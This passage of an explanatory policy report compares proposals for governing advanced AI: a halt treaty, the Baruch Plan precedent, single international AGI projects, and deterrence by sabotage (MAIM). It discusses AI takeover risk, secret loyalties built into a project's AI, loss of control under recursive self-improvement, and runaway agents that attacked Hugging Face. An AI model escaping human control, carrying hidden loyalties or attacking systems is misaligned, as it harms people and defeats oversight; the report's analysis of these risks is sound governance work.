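Others may fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it concentrates chips and has officials track scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They would define the new powers narrowly and require several countries to approve their use. These limits might restrain officials acting for the coalition, but they would do less to stop a government from using its own register of researchers against dissidents.

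### What the drafters doubt

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that better algorithms or new ways of building AI could make it less effective, and that the political will did not yet exist. The conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both warnings the following July.

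The first doubt has grown since then, because developers have trained much stronger models and use them in their own research. MIRI replies to the second doubt that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. If that happens, they will need a text to work from, and this draft at least has specific numbers and deadlines to negotiate.

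The drafters do not expect governments to accept everything at once. They suggest that the United States and China first renounce certain uses of AI, such as attacks on power grids, and begin to track chips at home. The two countries would then set up secure lines of communication and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would test inspections and negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles the secure lines, but neither government has publicly promised to give the other notice of a training run.

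## One international project in place of many

MIRI's draft treaty would stop everyone from training more powerful general AI. Other plans would make one exception, for a project that many governments own together. Their supporters hope that a builder with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, and that the world would still get the benefits of the technology. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy, when no other country had the bomb.

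### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee for a plan to bring atomic energy under international control. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report was named after Byrnes's deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, one worry was that people who only inspected would not know enough to recognise new threats. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the proposal in detail. The authority would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous reactors. It would study weapons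 as well as power plants, and sell countries fuel that the drafters wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. It would also spread its plants over many countries, so that if it collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would get all of them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan kept the proposed authority but left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no member of the Security Council able to veto it. The report had deliberately left out penalties so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

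Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of the process | Within three months |
| Who does dangerous work | The international authority | Nobody, though two UN committees would share information and watch over the ban |
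| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country, under its own laws; the veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal both while the United States went on making bombs and could still withdraw. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

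In late December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Two senior American science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but one later war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

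### Why it failed

Holloway puts most weight on Stalin, who launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin's papers show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement, since the proposal also helped Moscow look reasonable while it criticised the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

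Other scholars blame the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The historian Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Even Acheson considered Baruch's fight over the veto pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the Security Council voted.

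Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because they needed it to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better negotiators would have succeeded. They think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, and even that might not have been enough.

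The dates support Holloway's view, because Baruch's mistakes cannot explain a decision that Stalin made before Baruch was appointed. They do not prove that every plan would have failed under a different Soviet leader. Historians also know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and this is only one case.

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, several American generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. But the American public was tired of war, and the military had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. The American monopoly was not enough to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

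Some of these obstacles would be smaller for AI. China already has strong AI companies, so a freeze would not leave it with nothing, as it would have left the Soviet Union. Others would be larger, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to show everyone what it can do, and private companies build it, whereas governments controlled all nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate against any attack, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI.

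Governments would also have much less time to agree on an AI project. Eleven months passed between Byrnes's request and the vote, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted another 32 months. The second AI developer might be only four months behind the first.

### Two designs for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that one international institution develop advanced AI and that its members forbid anyone else from doing so. Their proposal is similar in spirit to the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

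Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill prefer another precedent, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network. They study it in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). MacAskill then worked out a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the design work in progress, expects many details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further.

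| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | A coalition that could include the United States and China | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Later members | Any country | Countries and large companies that buy shares and accept the rules |
| Control | No voting rule | Votes in proportion to shares, with 52% for the United States |
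| Who builds the AI | The consortium's own scientists | One or more existing companies, under contract |
| Largest training run allowed elsewhere | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP, or more with permission |
| Main protection against theft or seizure | A guarded site with no internet connection | Encrypted weights in several countries, and switches to shut down the data centres |
| Countries that stay out | No AI chips or equipment to make them | Shares and AI services if they stop frontier training; no AI-related trade if they do not |

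### The consortium

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits its scientists could understand. It would build more capable systems only once it had proved the existing ones safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, so the consortium might spend many years waiting, which would in practice be an agreed halt.

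Someone would have to decide when the proof was good enough. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, leaves this to "world leaders and AI experts" without explaining what happens if they disagree. Giving every member a veto would let one country block progress forever, but majority voting might let a few careless governments push the project ahead.

The limit for everyone else is the same as the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues would have cloud companies block training runs above it, since these companies already measure how much computing power their customers use. That would not catch a developer with its own data centres, so governments would also need inspections. The members would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

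Companies could keep making specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to stop training large general models, and the plan offers them no compensation or role in the project. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its new shareholders would fight a plan that gave them nothing. The consortium would also want to hire the companies' scientists, who would have to accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left.

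The project would first build narrow AI systems for science. Sharing a new cancer drug's formula with another country costs almost nothing, so every member could benefit from such discoveries. If the project later built safe general AI, the members would divide the profits. All countries could join the ban and share these benefits, but only a small group of trusted scientists would see the most sensitive research. The shared benefits would attract poorer countries, though these countries would depend on the scientists' honesty about what the project had built.

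Secrecy would matter even if the consortium built nothing dangerous. A method for getting the same abilities from a much smaller model might make the consortium's own systems easier to understand, but anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models far stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. The project stayed hidden from the American public, but Klaus Fuchs, who came to it with the British team, passed information to the Soviet Union.

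### The satellite model

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. The telephone company AT&T was already planning one, but it would have served mainly rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to reach poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a worldwide system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of its shares, and the public could buy the other half.

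Intelsat's founding agreements followed in August 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed at least another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some decisions, such as budgets and launches, the threshold fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

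By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Hadshar and MacAskill take this as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival network, which remained small.

MacAskill copies much of this structure. The United States would hold 52% of the shares in the AI project, and the other eight founders would split 15%. All countries in good standing would split 10%, half of it equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

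The allies would have less influence under these numbers than they seem to. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need all the other founders or some later members, because its 52% and the other founders' 15% make 67%, just over two-thirds. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is enough on its own. It would then need its allies only because of the rule on the founders' consent, which MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out and a real treaty would have to include.

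Companies would do much better than under the consortium. One or more of them would build the AI under contract, and the governments would pay for training runs three to ten times as large as the companies could manage otherwise. Firms worth more than $1 trillion could also become shareholders. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says that international organisations such as the UN are often badly suited to including private companies, and that many oppose including them. This arrangement avoids that problem. But the project would own the models, and companies that lost the contract would have to stop training frontier models for AI research.

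A company outside the project would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors would have to confirm that the model could not automate much AI research. That limit is about the size of the largest training runs of 2026, so developers could keep working at today's scale. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after 27 months a run at the limit could achieve what now takes a run ten times as large. The project could lower the limit, but by then the companies would have had two years to improve their methods using the models they already had.

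China could join, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But the terms would be unattractive. Based on its population, China would get about 1% of the shares for free, while the United States would hold 52%. In return, China would have to stop training frontier models while its main rival trained larger ones than ever. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946 to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

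The American government would need persuading too. MacAskill thinks it might join to secure chips and foreign scientists and to share the cost, which could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by 2030. Its allies could also put pressure on it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. He admits such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. At present, Trump rejects international regulation of AI, and OpenAI's leaders want many companies to compete.

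The agreement would also need renegotiating. Intelsat's founders promised to write permanent rules later, and from 1973 these limited the United States to 40% of the votes. The Europeans could expect better terms because they were catching up in satellite technology. MacAskill's treaty would likewise be temporary, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if the project had given the United States a decisive advantage by then, its allies would have little left to bargain with, so they should insist on the strongest protections at the start.

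### Would one project end the race?

Having fewer builders reduces the chances of an unsafe system, but a single joint project would still face repeated risk because it would train one model after another, and each could go wrong. The main benefit would be time to test each model without falling behind a competitor.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson question how large that benefit would be. They agree that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between American companies, but teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also has some good effects on safety, and a single project would have no rivals to produce them. Companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. In September 2026, OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's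 promise to admit outside evaluators.

A single project could slow the race with China or speed it up. If three equally large American developers pooled their chips, they could train a model three times as large as each could alone. By the estimate used earlier for chip controls, a Chinese follower would then need about five more months to catch up, or 11 if the model were ten times as large. The project could use that time to work on safety. MacAskill would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for more control over its development.

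China could respond by pooling its own chips. If three equal Chinese developers also merged, the extra five months would disappear. Hadshar and Davidson add that a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and that China might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Politicians might also find it hard to slow down a project they had created to beat China, even if it was well ahead, in which case the merger would have replaced a race between companies with a more dangerous one between states.

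A consortium that included China would avoid this as long as both countries kept the rules. But the slower the consortium worked, the more a secret project could gain by cheating. If the consortium spent three years on proofs, a hidden developer would have that long to overtake it. The consortium would therefore need inspections at least as strict as those needed for a halt with no exceptions.

### One target instead of several

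A single project could spend far more on security than any one company, and would have fewer separate systems to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make its model weights harder to steal. But a single project would also give spies a stronger reason to try, and they might start earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project might have more weak points than several small ones, because it would have more buildings and employees. Governments could also improve security at separate companies by setting standards and helping the companies meet them.

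International projects have the added problem that countries must trust each other with the technology. In the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader doubts that a project with many member countries could keep its technology from spreading, and thinks this alone might be enough reason to reject it. The objection is strongest for a consortium open to every country. The founding members MacAskill proposes include the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, but four other countries would also need access.

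He would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. This would protect stored copies fairly well. It would do less for a model in use, because the computers running it need the unlocked weights, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. The founders' leaders would also have switches that could shut down the data centres, but American soldiers could occupy a data centre and disconnect its switch. These measures could not rule out a seizure, but they would make one slower and more obvious, which might give the other founders time to react.

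### Who would control the only project

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. If the project's leaders built secret loyalties into its AI, no competitor would have the expertise to notice. The project would also be closer to the American government than any of several companies could be. And without competition, it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public at a low price, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison.

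They are very uncertain about this. Both think the risk of an AI takeover is below 10%, and a much higher risk could reverse their conclusion. They would also change their minds if governments proved unable to protect several projects from theft or keep them from racing.

MacAskill is more favourable, and tentatively thinks an international project is the best option that governments might adopt. He compares it with a project run by the American government alone, where adding eight other countries would put some limit on what a president could do with it. He shares the worry that an international project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The case for his plan therefore depends largely on whether the American government would otherwise take over AI development by itself.

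The voting rules might matter far beyond AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project's shareholders would then have written something like a world constitution that gave nine countries two-thirds of the votes.

Defenders of a single project have suggested several ways to limit its power. MacAskill would forbid the project from making its AI loyal to any one country or person. Hadshar and Davidson mention a project limited to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would spread the benefits and keep the project out of politics and advertising. But if the companies received the weights, there would be more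 places to steal them from, and the companies could use the models for their own AI research.

Hadshar and Davidson have seen no safeguards they consider strong enough, because a very powerful project could ignore its own rules. Separate companies would find that harder, since each would still face competitors with similar systems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that governments could instead leave the companies separate and require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That would slow the race without putting all the most advanced AI in one organisation, although each company would still have a reason to push for approval as soon as a rival got it.

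## Deterring a lead by threatening sabotage

If governments neither share a project nor agree on limits, one that falls behind can try to hold a rival back by sabotaging its AI project. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that great powers would turn to sabotage rather than let another country dominate them. If every government expects this, none should try for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

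### Why a state would attack

Their argument has four steps.

1. A country that alone controls superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else, possibly including a way to neutralise nuclear arsenals.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and carry out the threat if necessary, before the system was ready.
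4. A government that foresees this will not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about a country gaining dominance through full RSI, which they call an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defines it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. They fear that a country a few months ahead could start a recursion and leave everyone else far behind.

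MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage already exists, because frontier projects are easy to damage, and they want governments to make it more stable. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tests the prediction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each of three claims:

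- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome deterrence is supposed to prevent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find MAIM's logic fairly convincing and still expect it to fail.

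The first claim is open to doubt. Delaney points out that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of nuclear warheads ready to launch. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, did not see such a moment approaching. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic supports his view so far, but a government that expected a tenfold speed-up would have much more reason to attack.

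Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling chips and securing model weights. For competitiveness, they want countries to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI so that they do not fall behind.

A developer's security has to keep terrorists out for nonproliferation but leave the developer vulnerable to foreign states for deterrence. On RAND's five-level scale, that would mean stopping at about the third or fourth level. Delaney lists this among the policies for people who favour MAIM, because good visibility and effective cyberattacks make missile strikes less likely. But a rival that can get in to sabotage a project may also be able to steal its weights.

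### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response? | A nuclear attack | A rival's approach to AI dominance |
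| What is the response for? | To punish the attacker | To prevent an advantage |
| What has to be true of each side's assets? | Enough weapons survive a first strike | AI projects remain vulnerable to a first strike |
| How clear is the trigger? | Usually very clear | A matter of judgement |
| Does the victim need to know who attacked? | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
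| How long does it have to last? | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify limits |

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but don't think it counts against MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and think critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. That answers the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it also means that MAD's success is little evidence that MAIM would work. The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

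### Steps to make the threat more stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want governments to improvise. They propose several measures:

- Governments discuss which AI projects they would consider intolerable. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors want the United States to make its own position clear.
- They agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild and covert to severe and open, so that the other side can back down early.
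- Developers build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- Governments avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Inspections and technical checks gradually replace spying, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers.

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as its policy. For it to work, a rival must be able to detect a bid for dominance, both sides must understand what would trigger an attack, sabotage must stop the bid in time, and the victim must not respond with a larger attack.

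### Seeing the bid

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can watch each other well enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress, although better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less hardware than they expected. Governments would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, several of them at more than one site.

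A government may see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build self-improving AI, and sabotage it. It may also miss a new algorithm that gives the rival a lead, and do nothing. More spying would reduce both errors, but the rival cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its research or steal it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, argues that the proposal is circular. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten a more visible target, such as ordinary industry, but other states would resist that as blackmail. Abecassis later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, but the essay gives only his own views.

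Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government's mistakes have worse consequences if it has committed itself to attacking on such poor evidence.

In 2026 it became easier for foreign governments to follow progress toward full RSI in the United States without spying. Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads and told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. OpenAI published its agents' success rates.

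The final step became harder to see. METR's best evidence is redacted, Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models, and Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Its new restricted computing clusters will also make spying harder. A foreign intelligence service could therefore know that Anthropic was getting close without knowing whether people still directed the work. Embedded evaluators might know, but they do not report to foreign governments.

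The disclosures also came from American companies, which were already easier to watch than Chinese ones. Arnold thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because they work closely with a government that has few limits on domestic surveillance. If that is still true, China can now monitor frontier AI development in the United States better than the United States can monitor it in China.

### Agreeing on the trigger

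If a rival waits to attack until AI research is fully automated, it may be too late. Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement might produce a decisive weapon before the rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years.

The threshold is also easy to approach gradually. Abecassis compares this to slicing a salami, where no single slice seems worth a fight. For example, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026. A rival might tolerate that share but not 90%, and there is no obvious point in between at which to attack. Watching for models designed to do AI research wouldn't solve this, because a model trained to be better at programming in general will also be better at AI research.

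Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russian aircraft near NATO countries would probably go further if Russia were sure that nobody would shoot one down.

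Vague threats work best when the forbidden act is rare and serves no other purpose, such as attacking a power grid. AI companies, by contrast, automate more of their research every month because it is useful. A vague threat may therefore make a government cautious about full automation, but it gives a company little guidance on how much of its research it may automate.

Abecassis would move the trigger to something inspectors can count, such as the number of advanced chips made or concentrated in data centres. This would be much easier to monitor, and it would turn MAIM into a way of enforcing a halt, because states would have to stop well before the dangerous research began. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could later support earlier limits, but for now they want to deter only the most dangerous projects.

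### Whether sabotage works in time

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on a fragile chip supply chain and on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting the chain and the data centres would take money and effort that a developer needs for research.

Their critics expect sabotage to cause delays at most. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved copy. Abecassis has taken part in simulated crises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he has not yet seen it stop development. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

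A delay may be enough to prevent dominance. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by four months, its lead is gone. But the attacker would have to keep repeating the sabotage as the leader's defences improved, and it would have to target more than one company. If China disabled the leading American developer, two others might be only three or four months behind, and they would now be alert to sabotage.

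Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that even effective sabotage would deter anyone. A government that stops is certain to lose the project. If it continues and the rival's sabotage has a 90% chance of success, it keeps a 10% chance of dominance. It therefore gains nothing by stopping, unless the attack would do further damage or stopping would bring some reward.

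Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if the threat fails to stop a determined government, it could steer that government towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. Delaney suggests that the threatening state could also offer to limit its own AI as a reward. The threat would then help enforce a mutual slowdown, and each side would need to verify that the other was limiting its AI.

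### Keeping the response limited

In their earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Arnold, this might arise if each government fears that the other will attack when it believes a breakthrough is near, which gives both a reason to strike first. A state with little AI of its own, such as Russia, may be especially tempted to strike first because it can't hope to catch up.

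An escalation ladder is meant to slow this down. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival learns from the first, mild attacks that it has gone too far, and that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Both claims may be true, but not of the same attack, because a developer that suspects a software fault or blames the wrong country when its training run fails has received no warning.

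Runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face make such confusion more likely, because a rival could mistake their attacks for the start of a sabotage campaign. The new US–China incident channel might help prevent such mistakes.

Delaney gives some reasons to expect restraint. American voters care little about world dominance and would care a great deal about nuclear war. But Washington may think China is bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing, and politicians may not want to look weak. AI data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the country attacked could mistake a limited attack for a much broader one.

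### A decision in three weeks

Suppose state A learns that the leading AI company in state B has given most of its research computing to AI agents, and that its researchers now spend their days reading the results. In three weeks the company will move the work to a better-protected site, where A will no longer be able to watch or disrupt it. The agents may be designing their successor alone, or people may still be choosing the experiments.

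In three weeks, the company does six weeks' worth of ordinary research at double pace, or 30 weeks' worth at ten times the ordinary pace. How much A loses by waiting therefore depends on the company's pace, which is what A is trying to find out.

Let *p* be the chance that the project will give B dominance, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *w* the chance that the attack starts a war. If A considers a war as bad as being dominated, attacking reduces the expected harm when *p* × *s* is greater than *w*, or

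*p* > *w*/*s*.

The numbers in the table are invented.

| A's option | Chance of success (*s*) | Chance of war (*w*) | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert disruption | 30% | 3% | 10% |
| Large, open cyberattack | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Military strike | 80% | 60% | 75% |

If A's analysts put *p* at 20%, covert disruption looks worthwhile but the other two options do not. At that probability, though, four out of five such attacks would hit a project that posed no threat. A government may also be willing to act on weaker evidence when an attack is easier and quieter.

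A could first ask B for an explanation and an inspection. B might spend a week finding out what the company is doing and then refuse to let inspectors in. Officials in A may take the refusal as a confession, even though B would also want to protect the secrets of a harmless project. If B would refuse 90% of the time when the project is dangerous and 70% of the time when it is not, the refusal should raise A's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 24%, still well below the threshold for an open cyberattack.

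Two weeks remain. A can disrupt the project covertly, but the company may then restore a saved copy and hurry to the new site. Or A can wait and risk losing its last chance to act. If the two governments had already agreed on inspections, A could have spent the first week finding out whether people were still in charge. They would have had to reach that agreement before either suspected the other.

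### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND propose nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and keeping up in AI. Each country would also disperse and protect its data centres and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He argues that rivals have little reason to strike first if doing so can't cripple a country's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI projects more resilient, and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI.

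The safer approach depends largely on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's approach avoids the risk of a war over a false alarm, and countries have time to adapt to each other's advances. If recursive self-improvement could produce dominance within months, a rival could stop a well-protected project only with a much larger attack. Resilience would also not prevent a developer from losing control of its own system.

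The two approaches could be most dangerous together. If the United States dispersed and protected its data centres on RAND's advice, Chinese planners who believed in MAIM might see the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would then have a reason to attack before it was finished.
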